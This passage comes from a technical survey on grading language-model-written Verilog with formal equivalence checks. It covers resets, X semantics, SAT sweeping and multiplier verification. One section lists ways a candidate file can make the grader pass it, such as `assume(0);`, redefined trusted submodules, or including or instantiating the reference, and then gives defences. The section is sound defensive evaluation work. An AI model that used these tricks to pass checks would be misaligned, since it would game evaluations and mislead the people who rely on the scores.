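Some of the 44.2% may be failures of the formal set-up. If a design has registers without a reset, the tool may start the two copies with different values and report a difference unrelated to the logic. Counting timeouts as failures would also raise the figure. Jin and colleagues do not report how they handled these cases, or whether they ran a self-check comparing each reference with itself.

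Such problems can be common. In *NotSoTiny*, only 1,114 of 3,062 reference modules passed a self-check that compared each module with identical code, so a difference between designs could not have caused the other 64% to fail. *NotSoTiny* used a single general-purpose Yosys script, while Jin and colleagues used a commercial tool on other designs, so their failure rate may be very different. Khosh Solat and colleagues had to exclude 39 of VerilogEval's 156 problems from their own formal experiment, 26 because a sequential circuit had no reset and only three because the self-check failed.

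A faulty reference can also make a correct candidate fail. Bhadra found that RTLLM's reference for a divider fails its own testbench, for example when dividing 123 by 123. Any candidate that passes this testbench must behave differently from the reference, so an equivalence check would reject it even if it were correct. Bhadra confirmed the failure in only one simulator. The divider is one of 50 designs, so it cannot explain much of the 44.2%.

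The mutation scores allow a rough estimate of how many passing designs should be wrong. About 82.1% of GPT-4-Turbo's answers compiled and 51.3% passed. Let C be the percentage of answers that are correct, and m the share of wrong designs that the testbenches fail to reject. The passing answers consist of all the correct ones and a fraction m of the wrong ones that compiled:

$$C + m\,(82.1 - C) = 51.3$$

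In Bhadra's median design, the testbench missed 26% of the mutants. With m = 0.26, C is about 40, and about 21% of the passing answers are wrong. Across all designs, the testbenches missed 43% of the mutants, and with m = 0.43 about 46% of the passing answers are wrong. Weak testbenches could therefore account for all of the 44.2%, or for only about half of it. Both estimates assume that a model's mistakes are as hard to detect as mutants. Many are probably easier to detect, which would make both estimates too high.

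Nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's passing answers on RealBench's own modules also passed the formal check, which suggests that the check was not generally broken. But these answers may cover only a few modules, and RTLLM's references come from a different source. The safest reading of the 44.2% figure is as an upper estimate of the share of wrong designs. Publishing the counterexamples would help settle the question, because anyone could then replay them in a simulator.

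Testbenches can also reject correct designs. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) describes an audit of 120 pairs of problems and candidate designs. In six pairs, the testbench rejected the candidate because of simulator timing or starting values. Three of these candidates had the same logic as the reference but included a delay command, which made their outputs lag behind the testbench's clock. Synthesis ignores such delays, so they would not affect an equivalence check on the netlists.

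One of Yu and colleagues' tools holds the reset for 20 clock cycles and compares outputs only afterwards, to avoid false failures at the start of a simulation. But such a test cannot detect a design that fails to reset properly mid-operation.

### Where simulation has the advantage

Simulation takes little compute and always finishes after a fixed number of vectors, whereas a solver may search for hours without reaching a verdict. In Bhadra's experiment with transformed designs, four equivalence checks reached the 60-second limit, three of them on the same multiplier.

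Simulation can also handle much larger designs. RealBench includes four complete systems, such as a processor, which average about 3,500 lines of code and more than a million circuit cells. Jin and colleagues use testbenches for these systems and note that formal verification is slow for large designs. They add that a system can work even if its modules differ in detail from the reference.

A testbench can allow for differences in timing. For example, two correct memory controllers may take different numbers of clock cycles to answer a request. A testbench can wait for the answer and then check the data, but a strict equivalence check would reject a controller that is slower than the reference. A testbench can also run a program on a processor and check the final result, whatever the processor's internal timing.

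Simulation is also useful when the only formal specification comes from a language model. *VERI-SURE* (Liu, Zhou and Jiang, 2026) uses models to turn a written description into formal checks, including a small reference for the combinational parts. Because the models can misread the description, the system uses these checks only as debugging hints, and a design must still pass the benchmark's trusted testbench.

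When a trusted reference exists, a grader can simulate each design first and run the slower equivalence check only on those that pass, as Bhadra's grader does.

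## Preparing the reference and fixing what counts as the same

An equivalence check needs a reference design, but whoever builds the grader also has to decide which ports correspond, what values the registers start with, which inputs are allowed and when the outputs have to agree. Each of these choices can change the verdict on the same code.

### Ports, widths and parameters

*From Physical Devices to RTL Models* (2026) describes how engineers relate different descriptions of the same hardware. It lists what they need to match before comparing two models, including the ports with their directions and widths, the encoding of signals, the meaning of the clock and reset, the timing and the legal inputs.

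In Yosys, the `miter` command builds the comparison circuit, or miter, which feeds the same inputs to both designs and raises a signal when any output differs. The two modules must have the same interface, according to the *Formal verification* chapter of YosysHQ's manual.

Most graders deal with this in the prompt. In *VeriThoughts*, Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues (2025) had one language model write questions for existing Verilog code and a second model answer them, then compared the answers with the original code. With a simple instruction, the first model often left out the port names, so they told it to include the exact names of every module and its inputs and outputs. *GRADE-RTL* (2026), which evaluates generated RTL in several stages, also puts the reset convention in the prompt.

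A grader could instead pair leftover ports by width, but this is risky. A subtractor's two inputs have the same width, and swapping them turns a − b into b − a. Hand-written wrappers can also hide errors, because Verilog allows connections between ports of different widths and pads or truncates the value. An output that is one bit too narrow then goes unnoticed until a value is too large to fit.

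The two files usually define a module with the same name, so the grader renames one before loading both.

Parameters, which let one module set a width when it uses another, are easy to overlook. For example, the register `dffrle_s` in the VeriThoughts data has a parameter `SIZE` that defaults to 1. Yubeaton and colleagues' script sets no parameters, so it compares two one-bit registers, and a candidate that handles only the lowest bit correctly would pass. Repeating the check with other values of `SIZE` would catch this fault, though each proof covers only the value it used.

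### Modules inside modules

When a design contains smaller modules, the grader can compare the whole design or each module separately. Yubeaton and colleagues compare every submodule with its counterpart and accept the answer only if all of them match. This keeps the proofs small and shows where a fault lies, but it rejects some correct designs. Suppose the reference's inner module returns an inverted signal and the outer module inverts it back. A candidate that omits both inversions behaves the same from outside, but it is rejected because its inner module doesn't match the reference's.

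RealBench avoids this with its trusted submodules. The grader then has to make sure both designs use the trusted versions, even if the candidate's file contains its own submodules.

If a submodule is too large to analyze, the grader can treat it as a black box. Yosys replaces the box with a cut point, which lets the solver assign any values to the box's outputs. The copies of the box in the two designs must produce the same outputs whenever their inputs match. Otherwise the solver can assign 0 to one copy and 1 to the other, and even identical designs can fail the check.

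### The state in which both designs start

For a sequential design, the grader also has to choose the values in the registers at the first step. The following code describes a three-bit counter that runs from 0 to 4 and starts again:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset)       q <= 0;
  else if (q == 4) q <= 0;
  else             q <= q + 1;
```

A candidate has the same code except that it tests `q >= 4` instead of `q == 4`. The table shows the output `q` of both designs with `reset` at 0:

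| Clock edges so far | Reference, from 0 | Candidate, from 0 | Reference, from 5 | Candidate, from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

After a reset, neither counter can reach 5, 6 or 7, so the designs behave identically. If the solver may start both counters at 5, it finds a difference after one clock edge.

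Most graders should therefore begin with a reset. *Qihe* (2026), which presents a tool for analyzing Verilog without running it, describes the convention that a legal run begins with a cycle in which the reset is active. Yosys can simulate a reset sequence and save the resulting register values as the starting state for the proof. The grader needs the name of the reset port, the value that activates it and the number of cycles the reset takes. Hanna and Khasidashvili, who developed a sequential checker at Intel, count finding a reset sequence automatically among the most challenging tasks in the field.

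Starting every register at zero, as Yubeaton and colleagues' script does, is simpler and works even without a reset port. However, all zeros is not always a valid state. Suppose the reference encodes its three states as 0, 1 and 2, while the candidate uses three registers, exactly one of which is 1 at any time. With all registers at zero, the reference is in its first state but the candidate is in none of its states. The check can then reject the candidate even if it works correctly after a reset.

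The strictest choice is to let the registers start with any values, as long as matching registers in the two designs hold the same ones. *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (2026) describes a checker that does this for automatically translated designs. It pairs registers by name and width, then tries to prove that two designs in the same state give the same outputs and move to the same next state. If the proof fails, it compares the designs for eight steps from reset. For the two counters, it would find no difference and return the verdict "bounded", which does not count as a proof. The method suits translated code because the registers correspond one to one. A language model working from a specification may use different registers, which the checker may be unable to pair.

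The Yosys command `equiv_induct`, which *NotSoTiny* uses, proves that two circuits will not diverge once their outputs have agreed for a set number of cycles, but it does not prove that they agree during those cycles. YosysHQ's *Equivalence checking* calls this a weak definition of equivalence and suggests simulation to gain confidence that the circuits agree after reset. A grader that relies on this command needs a separate check of those first cycles.

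### Reset polarity and style

The register `dffrle_s` also shows that the type of reset can determine whether two designs match. The original code clears the register only at a clock edge, but the question written by the first model specifies an asynchronous reset. The second model generated code with an asynchronous reset, and the solver found a mismatch. Yubeaton and colleagues attribute the error to the question, not the generated code.

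Synchronous and asynchronous resets behave differently if the reset becomes active between two clock edges. To detect this, the check needs steps shorter than a clock cycle. The Yosys command `clk2fflogic` provides them by treating the clock as an ordinary signal. `async2sync` instead assumes that the reset changes only in step with the clock. Even under that assumption, a register with an asynchronous reset can clear one cycle earlier than one with a synchronous reset.

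The tool also needs a rule for a reset that ends exactly at a clock edge. Both commands let the register keep its reset value for one more cycle, whatever its data input is.

Opposite reset polarity has a larger effect, because a shared reset signal holds one design in reset while the other runs. *NotSoTiny* says that designs with different reset polarities or styles may pass if they start behaving alike within the checked depth. But designs of opposite polarity should normally fail the check if they share one reset input that the solver can change freely.

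A grader can reduce these differences by holding the reset active at the start, ignoring the outputs during that time and keeping the reset inactive afterwards. The check then no longer tests a reset in mid-operation, which Yu and colleagues' simulation tool also fails to test. If the specification defines the reset behaviour, it is better to leave the signal unconstrained so that designs with wrong resets fail.

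### Allowed inputs and the timing of outputs

By default, the solver tries every input, including those that can never occur. For example, a four-bit port that carries a decimal digit uses only the values 0 to 9. The specification may not define the behavior for 10 to 15, so two correct designs can differ on those values. An assumption such as `assume(digit < 10)` limits the proof to the ten legal values.

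Yosys applies such assumptions only if the grader turns them on. It also has an option to ignore counterexamples that involve division by zero, which has no numeric result in Verilog.

Every assumption narrows what the proof covers, so each one should come from the specification. Counterexamples are a good way to find missing assumptions, but engineers may be tempted to add one just because it makes a candidate pass.

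In many designs, an output matters only some of the time. For example, a module may put data on one port and raise a `valid` signal on another when the data is ready. *Arch* (2026) introduces a hardware language intended for AI models, with an annotation that marks data as irrelevant while `valid` is low. Equivalence checkers can use this annotation as a constraint.

A grader for ordinary Verilog can get the same effect by comparing `valid` in every cycle and the data only when the reference's `valid` is 1. It should not use the candidate's `valid` to decide when to compare, because a candidate that never sets `valid` to 1 would then pass without producing any data.

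The usual comparison at every clock cycle ignores what happens between clock edges (Nordstrom, 2016, *Comparing your design to itself*). The grader can instead allow a fixed delay between input and output. The checker in *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* takes a number L and tests whether the hardware's output equals the result for the inputs L cycles earlier. The task has to specify L, because a grader that picks L for each candidate will accept designs with different timing.

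### What X means in each tool

Simulators, synthesis tools and formal tools treat Verilog's X value differently.

In a simulator, X stands for an unknown value, but the simulator sometimes computes X even when the real value is certain. If `a` is X, it computes `a & ~a` as X, although a real circuit gives 0 whether `a` is 0 or 1. *Practical Approach Using a Formal App to Detect X-Optimism Related RTL Bugs* gives this example and another from arithmetic, where a single unknown bit in a three-bit sum makes all three bits X. The simulator can also produce a definite value that the chip would not always give, because it runs the `else` branch of an `if` statement when the condition is X.

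A synthesis tool treats an X that the designer assigns on purpose as a "don't care". *I'm Still in Love with My X* explains that engineers use it where they don't care whether the hardware produces a 0 or a 1. The tool can then choose whichever value gives a better circuit.

The two meanings of X together can hide faults. Turpin (2003), in *The Dangers of Living with an X*, describes designs that pass RTL simulation but fail netlist simulation. Engineers often miss such faults because they set their equivalence checkers to ignore them.

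For a grader, an X in the reference can be a way of leaving a choice open. This selector has three data inputs and a two-bit control signal:

```verilog
case (sel)
  2'd0: y = a;
  2'd1: y = b;
  2'd2: y = c;
  default: y = 1'bx;
endcase
```

Suppose the reference outputs X when `sel` is 3, while one candidate outputs 0 and another outputs `c`. If an X in the reference matches any value, both candidates pass. If the grader first replaces the X with 0, only the first passes. If the solver can choose the X's value separately in each design, the reference doesn't match a copy of itself.

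EQY, the equivalence checker in the Yosys project, follows the first rule. According to YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation*, it computes the reference with the values 0, 1 and X, and accepts any candidate value where the reference outputs X. It replaces each X in the candidate with an arbitrary 0 or 1, so a candidate that leaves an output undefined fails wherever the reference gives a definite value. Because the comparison works in only one direction, a grader that swaps the two designs would accept a candidate whose outputs are all X.

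This rule can be much too lenient if the reference has no reset. For example, the line `always @(posedge clk) q <= ~q;` flips a one-bit output at every clock edge. On a chip, `q` starts at 0 or 1 and then alternates. In the three-valued calculation, `q` starts at X and stays there forever, because inverting X gives X.

One faulty candidate always outputs 0. Another flips two registers at every clock edge and outputs the AND of them, which works only if both start with the same value. If they start with different values, one register is 0 at any given time, so the output is always 0.

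| Starting rule | Reference against itself | Constant 0 | Two registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All registers start at 0 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Each register starts at any value | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The reference starts at X, which matches anything | Pass | Pass | Pass |

None of the three rules gives the right verdict in every column. Adding a reset to both the reference and the task would solve the problem.

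### Keeping the candidate from changing the terms

The grader loads the candidate and the reference into the same tool, so the candidate's file can affect more than its own circuit. This can happen even when the model is not trying to cheat, because ordinary Verilog files often contain lines with such effects.

Assumptions are the most serious case. If the grader enables assumptions to enforce its own input limits, it also enables any in the candidate's file. A candidate containing the line `assume(0);` would then pass, because that line rules out every input and leaves nothing to compare. The grader should use the Yosys command `chformal` to delete the candidate's assumptions and assertions before adding its own.

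Extra modules in a candidate design are another risk, because one with the same name as a trusted submodule could replace it. The candidate could also instantiate the reference if it is loaded under a name the model can guess. The grader should accept only the modules the task requires and give the reference an unpredictable name.

A Verilog `define` in the candidate can change the meaning of code that the tool reads afterwards, so the tool should read the reference first or in a separate run. An `include` can pull in other files from the grader's disk, possibly the reference itself.

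`initial` blocks can give registers starting values that the finished chip may not have, so a candidate without a working reset might pass. Unless the task allows such values, the grader should reject these blocks or set the starting state itself.

The grader also needs a rule for checks that end without a proof or a counterexample. *GRADE-RTL* counts errors and timeouts as failures. *SpecLoop* (2026), which uses equivalence checks to test written descriptions of existing RTL, separates three cases: an original design that the tool cannot read, a candidate that does not compile, and a true mismatch. This prevents a faulty reference from counting against every model. Khosh Solat and colleagues leave unresolved results out of their statistics.

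### Comparing the reference with itself

A self-check puts the reference on both sides, so a failure can only come from the reference or the set-up.

Registers without a reset are one common cause. Nordstrom describes two others. An X that the designer assigned can take different values in the two copies, and so can the result of reading an array at an address that doesn't exist.

Some of these failures don't indicate a fault. Registers that only carry data often need no reset, because the first real data overwrites whatever they held. A check that starts comparing outputs at the first cycle will still fail, so the grader may need to wait a few cycles or compare only valid data. A missing reset is more dangerous in registers that control the design, because a state machine could start in a state it should never enter.

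Passing the self-check shows that the terms are not too strict for the reference, but they may still be too loose. Under the X rule, the flipping register passes against itself, but so does every candidate compared with it. Contradictory assumptions also let the self-check pass. Testing whether the grader rejects a few deliberately faulty designs would expose both problems. The Yosys command `mutate` can produce these designs.

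*RTL-BenchLS* applies a similar test to its bug-fixing tasks. It compares the code before and after each fix, and drops the pair if the two are equivalent or the tool cannot process them. This step reduced 267 pairs to 108.

The self-check should use the same tool and settings as the grading. For sequential designs, RTL-BenchLS reports using Conformal for self-checks but JasperGold for grading. If the two tools treat uninitialized registers differently, a reference could pass its self-check in Conformal and then fail against every candidate in JasperGold.

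Checking the reference against itself is easier than grading a real candidate, because identical circuits share all their internal structure, so a reference that passes this check quickly may still cause a timeout with a real candidate.

### How the filter changes the tasks

Benchmarks usually drop references that fail the self-check. *NotSoTiny* kept only 36% of its tasks because it was designed to need almost no manual work. Some of the dropped tasks might have passed with a suitable reset sequence or a few constraints.

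The VerilogEval problems that Khosh Solat and colleagues dropped fall into four groups:

| Reason | Problems dropped |
|---|---|
| Sequential circuit without a reset | 26 |
| Reference that the tool could not process | 6 |
| No generated answer compiled with matching ports | 4 |
| Failed self-check | 3 |

The four problems in the third row differ from the other dropped problems because their references may be fine. The model produced no usable answer in any of its eight attempts, so dropping these problems removes some of its worst results. A benchmark that compares models should count them as failures.

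Dropping the 26 circuits without a reset shifts the mix toward combinational designs, which are often easier to write. A model that solves 70% of the other 130 problems but only 40% of these 26 would score 65% on the full set and 70% after the filter. These percentages are invented, but an increase is plausible. In Yubeaton and colleagues' data, the answers that failed the equivalence check came from longer code and more often from sequential circuits. This is weak evidence about the models, because most of the failures that a reviewer examined came from faulty questions.

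The possible error is easy to calculate. If a benchmark keeps a share r of its tasks and a model solves a share s of those, its score on the original set lies between

$$rs \quad\text{and}\quad rs + (1 - r)$$

For NotSoTiny, r is 0.36. A model that solves 20% of the remaining tasks could have solved from 7% to 71% of the original 3,062. The extremes are unlikely, but a score on the filtered set is weak evidence about performance on the tasks filtered out.

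*RTL-BenchLS* has 10,028 designs after filtering by size, similarity, compilation and self-check. Only 971 of them, about 10%, come from real hardware projects, and these average 38 lines. The rest come from collections that researchers assembled to train language models. The benchmark describes all its designs as formally verified, but the self-check proves only that each design matches itself, so it cannot detect a bug in the design.

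Repairing a reference may be better than dropping it. Adding a reset keeps the circuit in the benchmark, but the prompt must then ask for the reset too. Khosh Solat and colleagues proposed starting all registers at zero to recover their 26 problems, but had not tested this as of August 2026. Starting at zero would let most of the references match themselves, but the check could then accept designs with faults like the one in the two-register candidate.

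### Checklist

- State the module name, ports, widths, clock edge, reset polarity and reset style in the prompt.
- Choose the parameter values to compare, and include more than the default.
- Load trusted submodules, and reject candidates that redefine them.
- Start from a reset sequence if the design has one, and record its length.
- Take input constraints from the specification, and confirm that some legal input remains.
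- Decide whether outputs must agree in every cycle, after a fixed delay or only when the reference marks them as valid.
- Decide what an X in the reference allows, and never give the candidate the same freedom.
- Remove assumptions from the candidate, and reject `include` directives, unexpected modules and unapproved starting values.
- Run the self-check with the same tool and settings as the grading.
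- Run several faulty designs and confirm that the grader rejects them.
- Report timeouts and tool errors separately from counterexamples.
- Publish how many tasks each filter removed, and how many of those were sequential.

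## Checking designs without memory

Comparing two combinational designs requires no starting state and no reset sequence, because neither has registers.

A two-input multiplexer is small enough to check by hand. It passes on `a` when the control input `s` is 0 and `b` when `s` is 1. The reference design states this directly:

```verilog
assign y = s ? b : a;
```

The candidate uses a different formula:

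```verilog
assign y = a ^ (s & (a ^ b));
```

The symbol `^` means XOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. If `s` is 0, the AND gives 0 and `y` equals `a`. If `s` is 1, `y` is `a ^ a ^ b`, which equals `b` because the two copies of `a` cancel.

### Joining the designs in a miter

The tool first reduces both designs to gates. Each gate output gets a name:

| Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|
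| p = s AND b | t = a XOR b |
| q = (NOT s) AND a | u = s AND t |
| y₁ = p OR q | y₂ = a XOR u |

It then connects the same `s`, `a` and `b` to both circuits and adds one more gate, m = y₁ XOR y₂, which is 1 exactly when the outputs differ. The combined circuit is called a miter. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (Liew, 2026) suggests that the name comes from its shape, since two circuits meeting at an XOR gate look like a bishop's miter.

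If the designs have several outputs, the miter has an XOR gate for each pair of corresponding outputs and an OR gate that combines the results. The designs are equivalent if the OR gate's output is 0 for every input.

Many tools store the miter as an and-inverter graph, which contains only two-input AND gates and inverters. Any combinational circuit can take this form. An XOR gate, for example, becomes three AND gates with inverters on some of their connections.

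### Turning gates into clauses

A SAT solver takes a list of clauses, each made of variables or negated variables joined by OR, and looks for values that make every clause true. The Tseitin encoding turns a circuit into such a list by giving each gate output its own variable and adding clauses that allow only the gate's correct behavior.

Feng and Abraham show how to derive the clauses from a truth table. For an XOR gate with inputs a and b and output y, four of the eight combinations of values are wrong. One of these is a = 1, b = 0, y = 0. The clause (¬a ∨ b ∨ y) is false for that combination and true for all others, so it rules out exactly that mistake. The multiplexer needs three kinds of gate:

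| Gate | Clauses |
|---|---|
| y = a AND b | (¬y ∨ a), (¬y ∨ b), (y ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b) |
| y = a OR b | (y ∨ ¬a), (y ∨ ¬b), (¬y ∨ a ∨ b) |
| y = a XOR b | (¬y ∨ a ∨ b), (¬y ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), (y ∨ ¬a ∨ b), (y ∨ a ∨ ¬b) |

Inverters need no clauses of their own, because the encoding can negate the variable instead.

The extra variables keep the list of clauses short. A chain of XOR gates that combines 32 inputs has 31 gates and takes 124 clauses to describe. Without variables for the intermediate results, the same function takes 2³² clauses, or about 4.3 billion.

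The multiplexer miter has ten variables and 24 clauses. The tool adds a 25th clause containing only m, which requires the outputs to differ. Any solution is then a counterexample.

### How the solver reaches a verdict

Modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver picks a value for one variable and works out which other values follow from the clauses. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a new clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it, then continues with another choice.

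Suppose the solver first sets s to 0. The clause (¬p ∨ s) then forces p to 0, and (¬u ∨ s) forces u to 0. If the solver next sets a to 0, both outputs become 0, but m requires them to differ, so the solver can add the clause (s ∨ a). Setting a to 1 instead makes both outputs 1, so the solver can also add (s ∨ ¬a). Together, the two new clauses require s to be 1 whatever the value of a. Combining two clauses to eliminate a variable is called resolution.

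With s at 1, all four combinations of a and b also lead to contradictions. The solver has then ruled out every possibility:

| `s` | `a` | `b` | Reference output | Candidate output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The clauses are unsatisfiable, so the designs are equivalent. The solver covered all eight input combinations in six cases because `b` has no effect when `s` is 0. In a larger circuit, one learned clause can rule out billions of combinations.

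A second candidate contains a mistake:

```verilog
assign y = (s & b) | a;
```

The candidate lets `a` through even when `s` is 1. The solver again finds that `s` cannot be 0. If it then sets `s` to 1 and `b` to 0, the reference output must be 0, so `m` forces the candidate output to be 1, which requires `a` to be 1. The resulting counterexample, `s` = 1, `a` = 1, `b` = 0, satisfies every clause and is the only one of the eight inputs that exposes the fault.

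The solution also includes a value for every internal wire, which helps locate a fault. Feng and Abraham also recommend checking which inputs affect each output. If an output depends on different inputs in the two designs, the problem is probably more serious than a few wrong values.

### Why similar circuits are easy

Passing the whole miter to a solver at once works for small designs. For larger ones, most tools use SAT sweeping, which looks for matching signals inside the two circuits and proves them equal one pair at a time. *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) describes the procedure:

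1. Simulate the miter on random inputs and group the signals that always had the same value.
2. Starting near the inputs, use the SAT solver to check whether two signals in a group can ever differ.
3. If they cannot, merge them, so that later logic in both circuits uses the same signal.
4. If they can, simulate the solver's counterexample and split any groups whose signals it separates.

Random simulation often suggests false matches. For example, an AND of 20 inputs is 1 for only about one in a million random input patterns, so it can look like a constant 0. The solver finds the pattern that makes it 1, and simulating that pattern may separate other false matches too. If the solver reaches its time limit on a pair, the tool leaves the two signals unmerged and moves on.

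Two 32-bit adders show why merging helps. Both work from the lowest bit to the highest and pass a carry `c` from each position to the next, but they compute it differently:

```verilog
(a & b) | (c & (a ^ b))   // first adder
(a & b) | (c & (a | b))   // second adder
```

The formulas differ only when `a` and `b` are both 1, and then `a & b` already makes the carry 1. Once the tool has merged the carries entering a position, it can prove the outgoing carries equal using only `a`, `b` and the merged carry. About 32 such proofs replace a search through 2⁶⁴ inputs.

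If a language model writes an adder in the usual way, its design will probably compute many of the same carries as the reference, even if the names and formulas differ, so the tool can merge those too.

### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram represents a Boolean function as a graph of yes-or-no tests. Each test checks one input and leads to another test or to the function's value, 0 or 1. The inputs always appear in the same order, and the tool merges identical parts and removes tests that make no difference.

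With a fixed order, every function has exactly one such diagram. Both versions of the multiplexer produce the same one, which tests `s` first and then either `a` or `b`. A tool can therefore compare two circuits without any search, by building a diagram for each output and checking whether the diagrams match.

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the inputs. Feng and Abraham illustrate this with a function of eight inputs:

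$$f = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8$$

Here multiplication means AND and addition means OR. If the diagram tests the inputs in numerical order, it has ten nodes, including the two final answers. If it tests all the odd-numbered inputs first, it has 32, because it needs separate branches for the combinations of those four values until it tests their partners. With 32 pairs, the first order takes 66 nodes and the second about 8.6 billion.

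Decision diagrams help with small circuits and with functions that have a good input order. For example, the XOR of 32 inputs needs only 63 tests in any order. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these diagrams were common before 2000 but need too much memory for large arithmetic circuits. SAT solvers have since become the main method, although many tools use both.

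### Why multipliers are hard

A binary multiplier works much like multiplication on paper. It ANDs every bit of one number with every bit of the other, then adds the results, called partial products, in their proper columns. A 64-bit multiplier has 4,096 partial products.

Designers can add a multiplier's partial products in different orders. An array multiplier adds one row at a time. A Wallace tree repeatedly reduces groups of three rows to two, with many additions in parallel, until a final adder can combine the last two rows. Both designs start with the same partial products and end with the same result, but most of the intermediate sums in one circuit have no counterpart in the other, so SAT sweeping has little to merge.

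The adders also contain many chains of XOR gates, which are hard for SAT solvers because an XOR gate's output is unknown until both inputs are known. With an AND gate, a single 0 input makes the output 0, so the solver can ignore the other inputs.

Chen and colleagues measured this on an industrial arithmetic circuit. Random simulation suggested 113 pairs of matching signals, and 48 remained after they removed pairs whose logic had the same structure as an earlier pair's. They then gave each pair to a SAT solver and to a program for exact simulation, which computes a signal's value for every possible input. The table lists some of the results:

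| Inputs | Gates | SAT solver | Exact simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 353 | 1.75 s | Under 0.01 s |
| 20 | 452 | 5.47 s | Under 0.01 s |
| 22 | 556 | 29.4 s | 0.02 s |
| 24 | 678 | 137 s | 0.08 s |
| 26 | 807 | 904 s | 0.65 s |
| 28 | 950 | No result in an hour | 2.94 s |
| 30 | 1,097 | No result in an hour | 13.3 s |
| 96 | 4,280 | Under 0.01 s | No result in an hour |

From 18 to 26 inputs, every two inputs added made the SAT solver three to seven times slower. Yet the solver immediately proved equivalence for the largest pair of designs in the table, which has 4,280 gates. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the density of XOR chains.

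They also report that exact simulation took four minutes to prove that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers are equal, which modern SAT solvers could not do in 12 hours. The drawback of exact simulation is its memory use. With 32 inputs, one signal has 2³² values, which take up 512 megabytes, and each additional input doubles that.

The tool HybridCEC chooses between the two methods for each pair of signals. On 50 industrial circuits, it proved 23 more than the sweeping command in the open-source tool ABC and was more than 100 times faster on 30% of them.

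The width of a multiplier therefore affects how hard it is to grade. Two 8-bit numbers have only 65,536 combinations, so the grader can try them all. At 32 bits there are too many to try. The comparison may still be easy if both files contain the expression `a * b`, because the tool will expand both copies in the same way. It becomes hard if the reference uses `*` and the model has written its own multiplier from adders.

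Better general-purpose solvers may not solve the problem. Liew cites an evaluation on multiplier benchmarks from 2025 in which Kissat, a modern solver, did no better than MiniSat, which is about twenty years old. Liew also proves a limit for one family of comparisons, `(x * y) * z` against `x * (y * z)`. For n-bit numbers and either array or Wallace-tree multipliers, any resolution proof that the two are equal has a size of at least

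$$2^{\Omega\left((n/\log n)^{1/4}\right)}$$

Ω means "at least some constant times". The bound grows faster than any fixed power of n. A solver based on clause learning implicitly builds a resolution proof, so it cannot avoid this growth, however well it chooses its next step.

The limit concerns the product of three numbers, and its constants are too weak to give a useful bound even at 64 bits, so it does not directly explain the failure on two 16-bit multipliers. Beame and Liew had earlier found proofs that `x * y` equals `y * x` for n-bit numbers, with size growing roughly as n⁶. At 64 bits, n⁶ is about 69 billion before constant factors, and solvers did not find such proofs in experiments.

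### Algebraic and word-level methods

Algebraic methods treat 0 and 1 as ordinary numbers and write each gate as a polynomial. NOT x becomes 1 − x, x AND y becomes xy, and x XOR y becomes x + y − 2xy. A half adder, which adds two bits, produces a sum bit x + y − 2xy and a carry xy. The carry counts double, so the xy terms cancel:

$$\text{sum} + 2\,\text{carry} = x + y$$

This makes it possible to check a 2-bit multiplier without splitting it into cases. The inputs are a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, and the output is s₃s₂s₁s₀. The lowest output s₀ is a₀b₀. One half adder adds a₀b₁ and a₁b₀, giving s₁ and a carry c. Another adds a₁b₁ and c, giving s₂ and s₃. Replacing the outputs of each half adder with its inputs gives

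$$\begin{aligned}
s_0 + 2s_1 + 4s_2 + 8s_3 &= s_0 + 2s_1 + 4(a_1b_1 + c)\\
&= a_0b_0 + 2(a_0b_1 + a_1b_0) + 4a_1b_1\\
&= (a_0 + 2a_1)(b_0 + 2b_1)
\end{aligned}$$

The last line is the product of the two input numbers, so the circuit is correct.

In a real netlist, synthesis may have merged and rewritten the adders until they are hard to recognize. If a tool replaces one gate at a time instead, the intermediate polynomials can grow to millions of terms. *Avoiding Big Integers* (Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen, 2026) presents TalisMan2.0, a tool that tries to recover simple relations like the one for the half adder. It samples the values of signals in part of the circuit, guesses a linear relation that fits them and uses a SAT solver to prove it. If it cannot find a suitable relation, it switches to replacing gates one at a time.

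The numbers in these polynomials also become very large, up to 2¹²⁷ for a 64-bit multiplier. TalisMan2.0 therefore calculates only remainders after division by several primes of about 16 bits. A nonzero integer divisible by all these primes must be at least as large as their product. With eight primes, the product is larger than any value the polynomial for a 64-bit multiplier can take, so eight zero results prove the circuit correct.

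The tool verified each of the 207 test multipliers, which were 32 to 128 bits wide, within 300 seconds. None of the five other tools tested verified them all. The tool verified 98 when it used only linear relations and 79 when it used only gate replacement.

Biere, Konrad and colleagues note in *Split-BDD Multiplier Verification Benchmarks* (2025) that algebraic methods still have trouble with heavily optimized circuits. TalisMan2.0 solved the 15 optimized circuits in its test set, though these all came from the same basic type of multiplier.

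Hofstadler and colleagues compare each circuit with the formula for a product, not with a second design, and mention equivalence checking only as a possible future use. A grader could use their tool for a task that asks for a plain multiplier. For a module that combines multiplication with other logic, someone would have to write a suitable formula or separate out the multiplier.

Similar circuits are easy to compare, so *ReVEAL* (2025) checks an optimized multiplier against a verified one with a matching structure. It infers how the optimized multiplier generates its partial products, how it adds them and which final adder it uses. It then selects a multiplier with that structure from a library of verified designs and runs an ordinary SAT-based equivalence check on the two. Because every multiplier in the library is correct, a wrong guess can slow the check but cannot make a faulty multiplier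 pass.

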